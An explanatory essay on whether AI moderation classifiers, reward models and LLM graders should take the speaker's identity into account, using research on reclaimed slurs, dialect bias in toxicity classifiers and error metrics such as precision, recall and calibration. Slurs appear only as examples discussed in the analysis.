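# Should AI judges of content take into account who the speaker is?

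## What a content judge sees, and how the speaker can enter its verdict

A content judge is an AI system that gives a verdict or a score on a text. Social media companies use them to find hateful posts. AI developers use them to choose the answers a model should learn from and to catch dangerous requests before a model acts on them. Whoever builds one has to decide whether it should judge the text alone or also consider who wrote it, and this choice changes verdicts in ordinary cases.

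A drag performer posts "What a faggy martyr" over a video of their own show, and a stranger posts the same words about the performer. Should the two posts get the same verdict?

An Instagram user shared a drag performance and called themselves a "faggy martyr." Meta, which owns Instagram, treats "faggy" as a slur and removed the post, although its rules allow slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way." Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised the case, according to Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025). The problem has since recurred. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) responds to a Board decision on five more posts, including a Greek podcast clip in which a drag queen uses a slur for gay men about themselves. Both cases led to summary decisions, which deal with errors Meta has already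 acknowledged, according to the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*.

Applying a rule like Meta's requires some idea of who is speaking. Sometimes the text provides this, as when the performer wrote about themselves. But "What a faggy martyr" doesn't indicate who wrote it, so a judge would need *speaker information*, which is anything it is told or infers about the author beyond the text. A judge is *conditioning on the speaker* if its verdict on the same text varies with that information. A *text-only judge* gets the text and no separate speaker information.

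### Four kinds of judge

A platform's *moderation classifier* receives a post, perhaps with the thread around it and some data about the account, and returns a category or a probability that the post breaks a rule. The consequences fall on the author. The sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms that report their decisions to the EU, has separate fields for the post's visibility, the author's earnings and access to the service. A single decision can fill all three fields by disabling the post, ending payments and suspending the service.

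Developers train a *reward model* on human preferences between answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, and developers then train another language model to produce answers that score high. A quirk in the scoring can affect every conversation the trained model later has. The reward model usually judges an AI's answer, so the speaker who matters is often the user, whose prompt may mention a profession or use a particular dialect.

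An *LLM grader* is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to score or compare texts. The instructions can be very short. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a paper on language models as labelers of online comments, the main prompt asks for a rating on a lettered scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic" and then gives the comment, with no information about who wrote it. Another version adds the comment being replied to and tells the model to rate only the reply. Whoever requested the grade may use it to label training data, rank rival models or decide whether to remove a post.

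An *oversight classifier* checks an AI system's requests, outputs or actions for danger or misconduct. Depending on the design, it receives a user's question, a draft answer or a log of the commands an AI agent has run. Its verdict can block the answer, stop the agent or send the case to a person for review. The speaker may be someone who claims to be a chemist, or another AI.

These names describe jobs, and one language model can do several of them. On some platforms, the same model is now both the LLM grader and the moderation classifier.

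### How far platforms rely on automated moderation

In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that automated moderation had to be temporary. Six years later it published a post titled *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

Meta is partway through shifting content review from people to AI. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting that large language models have taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that AI is to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Meta (2026) has said that people will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against a disabled account and reports to law enforcement.

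The widest public count of moderation decisions comes from the European Union. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that removes, hides or demotes a user's content must explain why and file a copy of the explanation in a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days from 367 platforms, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. Many of these decisions concern goods for sale rather than speech, since unsafe or prohibited products and consumer information are the second and third most reported violations. The automated share is higher on TikTok, a video platform. TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos between April and June 2026, about 0.4% of those its users published, and automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

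Detecting a violation is only part of deciding on it, though, and companies label their decisions in different ways. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although they followed the posts almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but filed no decisions as fully automated. The 43% is therefore more likely too low than too high.

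How well AI moderates content is disputed. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but say the systems remain weak on sarcasm, humor and coded language. Readers often can't understand these kinds of speech without knowing who is speaking.

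Reversals give a rough idea of how many mistakes platforms make. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). TikTok alone reinstated about 6.3 million videos in the quarter above, roughly one for every thirty it removed. Neither figure is an error rate, because many people never appeal.

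### What a judge can know about the speaker

Speaker information comes in several kinds, and they differ in how the author came by them and in whether anyone can check them.

| Speaker information | How the author comes by it | Can the judge's operator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Group, such as ethnicity, religion or sexuality | Mostly inherited or unchosen; religion can be a choice | Rarely, and asking is intrusive |
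| Dialect | Inherited from family and neighborhood, though many speakers switch | It shows in the text, but it is weak proof of group |
| Conduct record: an account's past posts, violations and penalties | Earned | Yes, from the platform's own logs |
| Stated role ("I'm a nurse") | Chosen, at the moment of typing | Not from the statement alone |
| Verified credential | Earned | Yes, with whoever issued it |
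| Human or AI author | A fact about what produced the text | Yes for an operator's own AI agents, with difficulty elsewhere |

For slurs, the relevant group information is whether the author belongs to the group that the slur refers to. An *in-group author* does, and an *out-group author* does not. A gay man is an in-group author for "faggy" and an out-group author for most ethnic slurs.

Platforms already look beyond the text, mostly at account activity. In one of Meta's early tests, an AI system prevented an account takeover by combining three signals: a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each looks harmless to a human reviewer on its own. Few people would object to a judge that uses such signals, because they concern what somebody did with the account, not the owner's group. Group and dialect raise harder questions because authors did not choose them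 and cannot easily change them. Stated roles are hard to trust because anyone can type one.

### The verdict with and without the speaker

Two probabilities capture the difference between the designs. The first is

P(harmful | text),

the probability that a post is harmful given its wording. Of all the occasions on which people post exactly these words, it is the share that do harm. The other is

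P(harmful | text, speaker),

which narrows the count to posts of the same words by speakers of one description.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people post "What a faggy martyr." Forty are in-group authors, and two of their posts are harmful. Sixty are out-group authors, and 48 of theirs are. The probability is then 0.05 for an in-group author and 0.80 for an out-group author, and the text-only figure is the average of the two, weighted by how many of each there are:

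P(harmful | text) = 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.50.

A text-only judge has to treat all hundred posts alike, so it gets fifty wrong whether it removes them all or leaves them all up. A judge that knows the author's group can remove the sixty out-group posts and leave up the forty in-group ones, which reduces the errors to fourteen. It wrongly removes twelve posts by out-group authors who meant no harm, perhaps friends quoting the performer, and wrongly leaves up two by in-group authors who meant harm. Group membership is therefore useful evidence about a post, but the errors that remain still matter.

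The text-only figure also depends on the mix of speakers. If eighty of the hundred authors were in-group, it would fall to 0.20, even if the words and how each group uses them stayed the same. A text-only judge trained on posts from one community can therefore be badly wrong about posts from another.

For many texts, the two probabilities are equal. A link to a fake bank login page, for example, does the same damage whoever posts it, so information about the speaker adds nothing. The arithmetic also depends on a prior decision about which posts count as harmful, and people who agree on every number may still disagree about that decision.

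### Three routes into the verdict

The operator can most directly bring the speaker into the verdict by giving the judge information about them as an explicit input. This can be a field next to the text, such as the account's number of past violations, or a line in an LLM grader's prompt stating that the author is a verified physician. The judge computes its score from both the text and this information, so the same text can score 0.8 or 0.1 depending on what the operator adds.

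A judge can also pick up information about the speaker from spelling, grammar, slang and topic, even when nobody supplies it. A model trained on examples in which certain features went with certain labels will respond to those features, whether or not they bear on harm. This can help, for instance when in-jokes and a friendly tone suggest that a slur passes between friends. It can also produce dialect bias, in which texts that differ only in dialect get different scores. African American English is the variety researchers have studied most. Deleting the author field doesn't remove these cues, so who the speaker is may still considerably affect a text-only judge's verdict.

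The last route is to vary the threshold by speaker, without changing the score. A judge usually returns a number, and the operator compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. If the threshold is 0.5 for one group of authors and 0.7 for another, a post that scores 0.6 comes down if its author is in the first group and stays up if its author is in the second. An operator might set a stricter threshold for accounts with a long record of violations, or set thresholds by group to even out errors, which brings in competing criteria of fairness.

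An auditor can find explicit inputs by reading the code or the prompt, and thresholds by reading the settings. Inference from style appears in none of these, so the auditor has to give the judge pairs of texts that differ in style but not in content and compare the scores.

### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a moderation classifier reads 1,000 posts, of which 100 really are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
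|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of posts that really are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that deserved it: 80 of 125, or 64%. *Recall* is the share of harmful posts that the judge caught: 80 of 100, or 80%. A lower threshold usually raises recall at the expense of precision, so researchers often report a single figure that combines the two, *F1*:

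F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A judge with perfect precision and 1% recall has an F1 of about 0.02.

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that the judge flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. It is the number that matters most to people who have done nothing wrong. It is easy to confuse with precision, but precision also depends on the base rate. If the base rate were 1%, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would drop from 64% to about 14% because there would be so few harmful posts to find.

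*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% here. When harm is rare, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is, since a judge that flagged nothing would still reach 90%. In an example that Trujillo and colleagues collected from the platforms' own EU reports, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015 for its moderation of user content. At face value, the system catches three of every 2,000 violating items. If all of YouTube's figures describe the same set of items, only about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, which would explain the high accuracy. A reporting error is also possible, since Trujillo and colleagues found many inconsistencies in the same comparison.

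A judge is *calibrated* if its scores match how often the texts are harmful, so that about 70% of the texts it scores at 70% are harmful. Suppose the classifier in the table gives every flagged post a score of 64% and every other post a score of 2%. It is calibrated, because 80 of the 125 flagged posts are harmful and so are 20 of the remaining 875. But suppose the flagged posts come from two groups of authors, with 5 harmful posts out of 25 in the first group and 75 out of 100 in the second. Calibration *within groups* requires the scores to be accurate for each group separately, and here 64% is far too high for the first group, where 20% of flagged posts are harmful, and too low for the second, where 75% are.

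## Deciding whether the speaker changes the right answer

Anyone who counts a judge's errors needs a list of right answers. Most posts need only one answer, but some need two, one for an in-group author and one for an out-group author. Anyone who lists only one answer for those posts will count some correct verdicts as errors. A builder therefore has to decide early whether the speaker changes the right answer or only helps a judge find it.

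### Part of the harm, or a clue to it

An AI judge may not be able to determine whether a linked bank login page is fake. If the account that posted the link opened this morning and has already posted it 300 times, the page is probably fake. Once somebody inspects the page and finds that it belongs to the bank, the account's history no longer bears on whether the page is fake. The speaker has *evidential relevance* here, meaning that information about them helps establish a fact that would be the same whoever spoke.

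The case of the drag performer who called themselves a "faggy martyr" is different because a judge could know exactly what the words mean and still need to know who wrote them. Mocking yourself is a different act from mocking someone else. The speaker's identity has *constitutive relevance* when it is part of what makes the text harmful or harmless.

Write F for the fact that a rule is about, such as whether the login page is fake. The speaker is only evidence if

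P(harmful | text, F, speaker) = P(harmful | text, F),

which means that speaker information makes no difference to a judge that already knows F. If the speaker is part of the harm, no fact that leaves the speaker out can make the two sides equal.

The wording of a rule usually shows whether the speaker is only evidence or is part of the harm. A ban on fake login pages doesn't mention the author, but applying Meta's exception for slurs used "self-referentially" requires some idea of who the author is. This difference affects what information a builder should collect. When the speaker is only evidence, better evidence can replace information about them, so a judge that can open the link has little need for the account's history. Reading the text more carefully is less reliable when the speaker is part of the harm, because it helps only if the text reveals the author.

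Intention is harder to classify because it is a fact about the author but not about their ethnicity or sexuality. Whether a message is a threat, for example, may depend on what its author intends. A judge that guesses the intention from the author's group is using group membership as evidence, even if the intention is part of the harm.

Language models readily make such guesses. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same jokes and changed only who told them to whom. When a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models judged it malicious 73.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, the figure was 44.3%. Neither person belonged to the group in the joke, so self-mockery and reclamation can't explain the difference. The models could have answered that the intent was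 uncertain but rarely did.

Kim and colleagues accept that the same words can mean different things from different people, so they don't conclude that a judge should treat all speakers alike. They object to models using race as a stand-in for intent. There is a moral case against inferring intent from a speaker's group even where the group does predict it, but that case is much weaker where the rule itself depends on who is speaking.

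### How slurs depend on the speaker

A speaker *uses* a word by applying it to somebody, and *mentions* it by talking about the word or reporting that someone else said it. "A man called me that on the bus" mentions a slur, as does a post about whether a newspaper should print it. Mentions are seldom attacks. They can still hurt readers, as Ritchie (2017) points out in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*. Quotation marks or a verb such as "called" often make mentions recognizable, so a text-only judge can handle many of them.

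Reclaimed slurs are harder because the speaker actually uses the word. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) sets out the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In *pride reclamation*, members of a group adopt the word as a public name for themselves, and outsiders may eventually use it too. The standard example is "queer", which activists took up in the 1980s and early 1990s. Universities now have departments of queer studies. In *insular reclamation*, members use the word among themselves to express solidarity against oppression and don't invite outsiders to use it. The standard example is the n-word.

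A judge therefore needs to know less about the speaker as pride reclamation succeeds, but the speaker's group still matters with insular reclamation. Both kinds of reclamation take years, and the old insulting meaning usually survives alongside the new one, so a rule written for a word today may be wrong in a decade.

Anyone can use "bank" to mean the side of a river, but outsiders can't choose the friendly meaning of a reclaimed slur, and philosophers disagree about why. Ritchie suggests that the friendly meaning includes an unspoken "we." A woman who says "we get paid less than men" can use "we" to mean women, but a man can't. If reclaimed slurs work like this, only members of the group can express the friendly meaning, so what the word means depends partly on who says it.

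Claudia Bianchi, whose view Jusińska compares with Jeshion's, thinks members of a targeted group repeat a slur to reject the contempt in it, much as people do when they speak ironically. This depends on whether listeners can recognize that rejection, and the speaker's membership in the group is "strong evidence" of it. An outsider may also reject the contempt but can rarely make that clear to someone who merely overhears, and most readers of a public post are in that position.

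The two views differ on trusted outsiders. *Who Reclaims Slurs?* (Cepollaro and López de Sa, 2022) presents cases in which outsiders successfully reclaim a slur. These cases fit Bianchi's account more easily, although Ritchie allows that an outsider may occasionally gain insider status. Ritchie also notes that group members can still use the word as an insult.

A builder doesn't have to settle this dispute, but someone has to write the rule. If the rule exempts members of the group, the judge needs information about the author's membership. If it exempts anyone who is clearly not expressing contempt, membership is one clue among several, along with the thread, the users' relationship and the author's earlier posts.

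### The same posts with two kinds of author

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) had people label the same posts twice, once supposing an in-group author and once supposing an out-group author. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how often the author's group changes the verdict.

They began with tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and picked those that used slurs in a possibly harmless way but that Detoxify, an automated toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. They replaced each slur with a gap to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another ... coworker," and filled the gap with each of eight slurs for queer and transgender people. Six gender-queer annotators, people whose gender falls outside social norms, labeled the resulting posts, two to a post.

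The annotators labeled 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed the author was in-group and 82.4% when they assumed the author was out-group. In-group posts were more likely to be labeled harmful if the author applied the slur to someone else. The distinction between use and mention mattered most for out-group posts, which were less likely to be labeled harmful if the author was quoting the slur, recalling an incident, discussing the word or objecting to someone else's use of it.

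Part of the gap comes from the definition of harm that Dorn and colleagues gave the annotators. Nine of its eleven conditions apply only to out-group authors, including using a slur "in a pejorative way" and negatively stereotyping a minority. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, apply to everyone. Because the definition already made harm depend partly on the speaker, the percentages show how much difference such a rule makes on these texts, but they can't show that the rule is right.

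The definition may also have hidden differences between the slurs. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the labels, even though "queer" has been reclaimed much more fully than most of the other seven and one would expect annotators to be more tolerant of outsiders who use it.

The sample is small too. All six annotators came through one network, Queer in AI, and Dorn and colleagues dropped 88 posts on which annotators directly contradicted each other. The two percentages are also based on slightly different sets of posts, 752 for in-group authors and 641 for out-group authors.

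### The fewest errors a text-only judge can make

These labels put a floor under the errors of any text-only judge, however well it reads. Treat the two percentages as if they described the same set of texts. The share that is harmful from an out-group author exceeds the share that is harmful from an in-group author by

82.4% − 15.5% = 66.9%.

At least 66.9% of the texts therefore need different verdicts for the two kinds of author. The true share is higher if some texts are harmful only when an in-group author posts them.

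Now let half the authors come from each group, so that each text appears equally often from both. A text-only judge has to give the same verdict to both versions. On every text that needs two verdicts, it gets half of the posts wrong:

0.669 × 0.50 ≈ 0.33.

So it must get at least about 33% of posts wrong. If it removes all the disputed texts, every one of these errors takes down a post by an in-group author. If it leaves them all up, the errors are harmful posts by outsiders that the people targeted by the slur have to read.

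Next, give the judge a signal of the author's group that is right 75% of the time. It can ignore the signal on texts that need only one verdict and follow it on the rest, where it will be wrong a quarter of the time:

0.669 × 0.25 ≈ 0.17.

An unreliable signal thus halves the minimum error, but only because the two groups are the same size. On a forum where 90% of authors are in-group, a text-only judge could leave all the disputed texts up and be wrong about roughly 7% of posts. Following the signal would raise the error rate to 17%. A signal like this helps only if it is right more often than guessing that every author belongs to the larger group.

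Dorn and colleagues picked texts that were likely to be ambiguous, so the effects would be far smaller in real traffic. If one post in a hundred resembled theirs, a text-only judge would misjudge at least about 0.33% of all posts. That would barely change an overall accuracy figure, but people who use reclaimed slurs every day would notice the errors.

### When members disagree

The calculation assumes that each text has one right answer for each kind of author. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues give reason to doubt this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). They studied three communities and a slur for each: LGBTQIA+ people and the f-word, Black people and the n-word, and women and the b-word. They selected 100 texts per slur from about 12,000 tweets and several existing hate speech datasets, and members of each community labeled them. Among other questions, they asked these labelers whether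 a moderation system should report the text as hate speech if the author was in-group, and whether it should if the author was out-group.

Agreement was very low. The table shows it as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high.

| | Agreement: is it derogatory? | Agreement: report if in-group? | Agreement: report if out-group? | Perspective's gap, in-group | Perspective's gap, out-group |
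|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Some disagreements came from what annotators knew. One thought a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements were about which group a slur belongs to. A trans interviewee thought the f-slur belonged to gay men who aren't trans, and so didn't feel entitled to reclaim it. A judge that recorded this person as "LGBTQIA+" would have treated them as an in-group author for that word, contrary to their own view.

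The samples are very small. Twenty-one people completed the labeling, with six to nine people labeling each slur, and seven gave interviews. Chance and colleagues recruited them through networks for people who work in AI and don't claim that they represent their communities.

A speaker's group membership doesn't settle what they mean. Members can insult each other with the word, outsiders can sometimes use it kindly, and members who read the same post disagree about its meaning. This is a good argument against a rule that automatically clears every in-group author. Even under Dorn and colleagues' lenient definition, such a rule would wrongly leave up about one in-group post in six.

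The speaker may still matter. Alpha measures whether annotators agree on which texts to report when they all suppose the same kind of author, and it doesn't compare their answers across the two suppositions. For example, suppose that for every text, two of six annotators would report it if the author were in-group and five would if the author were out-group, but which two and which five changes from text to text. Their agreement would be no better than chance under either supposition, even though the majority verdict on every text would depend on the author.

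The last two columns of the table suggest that something like this happened with the n-word. They concern Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit that is now being retired. It sees only the text, so it gives one score whoever the author is. Chance and colleagues compared its score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each text:

gap = average of |share who would report the text − Perspective's score|.

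For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed an in-group author and 0.14 when they assumed an out-group author. Perspective scored all these texts roughly as if outsiders had written them, and none scored below 0.40. Across all three slurs, the average gap was 0.30 for an assumed in-group author and 0.22 for an assumed out-group author. For the b-word, the gap was larger when annotators assumed an out-group author, perhaps because people of every gender now use the word so widely.

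Perspective's score for a text is the same in both columns, so the difference between the columns must come from the annotators' answers. For the n-word, the share of annotators who would report a text must have changed by at least 0.42 − 0.14 = 0.28 on average when the supposed author changed. That is equivalent to between one and two of the six annotators changing their answer on a typical text. For the other two slurs, the columns are too similar for this calculation to reveal much, and Chance and colleagues found no significant effects in their own statistical model of when the author changes the decision.

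Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed much more than Chance and colleagues' participants, scoring 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for out-group authors on a comparable scale. But they had a written definition of harm, and the worst disagreements weren't counted. Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked people what they personally would want. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what the rule should be, which a platform can reduce by writing one down. A written rule can't do much when one reader recognizes a tweet as a song lyric and another doesn't.

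### Telling a model who wrote the post

Even if the speaker changes the right answer, information about the speaker helps only a judge that can use it. Dorn and colleagues tested three language models from 2022 and 2023, all far weaker than today's: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The first prompt gave the definition of harm and a post. The second also stated whether an in-group or out-group member had written the post. The third added four worked examples with explanations (*chain-of-thought prompting*). The table gives the F1 scores for identifying the posts that annotators labeled harmful.

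| | In-group: text only | In-group: group stated | In-group: with examples | Out-group: text only | Out-group: group stated | Out-group: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Stating the author's group raised GPT-3.5's F1 by 0.09 for both in-group and out-group authors, but it helped LLaMA 2 only with out-group authors. Both models did best on in-group posts when they were also given the worked examples. Neither the stated group nor the examples improved Mistral's results for in-group authors.

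The F1 scores understate how often the models at first wrongly flagged harmless posts by in-group authors. Combining each model's precision and recall with the base rate of 15.5% gives its approximate false positive rate. Given only the text, GPT-3.5 flagged about 80% of the harmless in-group posts and LLaMA 2 about 70%. When the models were also told the author's group and given worked examples, these rates fell substantially, but only to about 37% and 21%.

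GPT-3.5's improvement came with a drop in recall on harmful out-group posts, from 0.80 with only the group stated to 0.53 with the examples. It had apparently become more lenient toward everyone. LLaMA 2's recall on out-group posts stayed at about 0.80. An auditor who checked only in-group posts would have missed this difference between the two models.

Dorn and colleagues also looked at 464 posts in which the author's wording, such as "us," shows that they are in-group. No model scored an F1 above 0.24 with any prompt, and Dorn and colleagues concluded that the models failed to use these cues. Cohen (2024) reported in *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news article from Dorn's university, that models were sometimes right less than 24% of the time, but F1 does not measure how often a model is right.

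A simpler explanation for the low F1 is that very few of these posts were harmful. All the recall figures for this set are multiples of one-fifteenth, so probably only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. At such a low base rate, even a fairly good judge would have low precision. GPT-3.5's false positive rate from the text alone works out at about 60% on these posts, compared with 80% on the full set. That is still very high, but the drop suggests that the model responded to the cues, or at least rated these posts as less harmful.

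No one appears to have repeated this experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which tested models from 2024 and earlier. It asked eight AI systems, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, to tell reclaimed uses of a slur from derogatory ones in the 300 texts from Chance and colleagues' study. For the systems that accept instructions, it compared a short prompt with a longer one that told the model to assume an in-group author and defined the two kinds of use. Because the longer prompt did both, the test can't isolate the effect of knowing the author's group.

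The longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model, and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat, a smaller model trained on chatbot conversations. A system that labeled every text a reclaimed use would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that figure, and only with the longer prompt. The annotators who supplied the correct answers had assumed an in-group author, and the short prompt left out that assumption.

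Chance and Chang found the same general leniency as in GPT-3.5 when they tested ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, which takes a written policy as part of its input. When they added a sentence saying that reclaimed slurs don't break the rules, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the best result among the moderation models. But the scores it gave to derogatory posts fell along with those it gave to reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the average drops were almost equal, 0.13 and 0.15. The model had mostly become less likely to flag any slur. This looked like progress because it had been flagging too many and most of the test texts were reclaimed uses.

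Current models may do much better on this task, but Kim and colleagues' results give a reason to check. Their five models included two from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a version of Grok 4, and both responded strongly to the speaker's identity even where it should have made no difference. A builder therefore needs to test a judge both on reclaimed slurs, where changing the author should change the verdict, and on texts such as jokes about an unrelated group, where it shouldn't. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes a shared task on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs with one track for the text alone and another that adds the author's profile. Comparing the two can show whether information about the real author, rather than a supposed one, makes a judge more accurate.

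## Measuring how a text-only judge treats dialects

A text-only judge can treat speakers differently without being told who they are, because people from different communities write differently. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday." *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the first version a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%. The right verdict on some reclaimed slurs depends on who is speaking, but this sentence is harmless whoever writes it, so the speaker's dialect should not have changed the score.

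### How annotators' mistakes become false positives

Most moderation classifiers learn from posts that people have labeled. An annotator who doesn't know a dialect may mistake an ordinary phrase for rudeness. If many annotators do this, a classifier trained on their labels will treat the dialect's words as signs of offense and flag harmless posts that contain them.

Sap and colleagues looked for this pattern in two widely used collections of tweets. One, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other, from 2018, has about 100,000 labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The table shows how the 2017 classifier did on tweets held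 back from training. "White-aligned" tweets use wording typical of mostly white neighborhoods.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Called offensive, of tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Called harmless, of tweets that annotators had labeled offensive or hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly called tweets in that dialect offensive five times as often. This is possible because annotators had labeled nearly all of these tweets offensive. The share labeled offensive must be at least about 88% for the first two rows of the table to be consistent, so a classifier that flagged every tweet in the dialect would have looked accurate. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favored speakers of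 African American English.

Part of this imbalance arose before anyone labeled the tweets. The 2017 researchers searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech list, and speakers of African American English often use some of those terms, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019).

The 46.3% probably understates the problem, because the test treated the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did too, that counted as a success. Biased labels distort calibration checks in the same way.

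Annotators' ratings vary with their beliefs as well as their knowledge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises earlier research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on that scale.

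### Telling annotators about the author

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label tweets differently if they knew more about the author. They showed 1,351 tweets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group saw only the tweet, another saw it with its likely dialect, and a third saw it with the author's likely race. Software had estimated both from the tweet's words. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

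| | Tweet only | Dialect stated | Race stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites this experiment as a reason to assume the original labels were wrong.

But besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions told workers that the suffix "-ass" and a common spelling of the n-word are considered harmless in African American English, or when Black people use them. Workers who rated such tweets as harmless may just have been following instructions. They may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that workers change their labels when they get information about the author together with a short guide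 to the dialect, but it can't show which of the two caused the change.

A builder can easily include such a guide in the annotators' instructions without guessing anyone's race. This should be enough for "his ass," which is harmless whoever says it, but not for the n-word, where the right label may depend on who is speaking.

### How much slurs contribute

Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets. The classifiers used only the words and short phrases in a tweet. The researchers then ran them on two large sets of tweets, one "black-aligned" and one "white-aligned". The table shows one label from each dataset.

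| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, labeled by researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| 2016, labeled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017, labeled by crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 2017, labeled by researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 2018, labeled by crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

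The classifiers gave only one label, racism in the first dataset, more often to white-aligned tweets, and they gave it to almost no tweets from either group.

Davidson and colleagues then compared only tweets that contain the same word. When a tweet contained the n-word spelled with a final "-a," the classifier trained on the 2017 crowdworkers' labels flagged it as hateful or offensive 99.6% of the time if it was black-aligned and 99.2% if it was white-aligned. These nearly equal rates still affect black-aligned tweets more, because the word appears in 2.25% of them and only 0.15% of white-aligned tweets.

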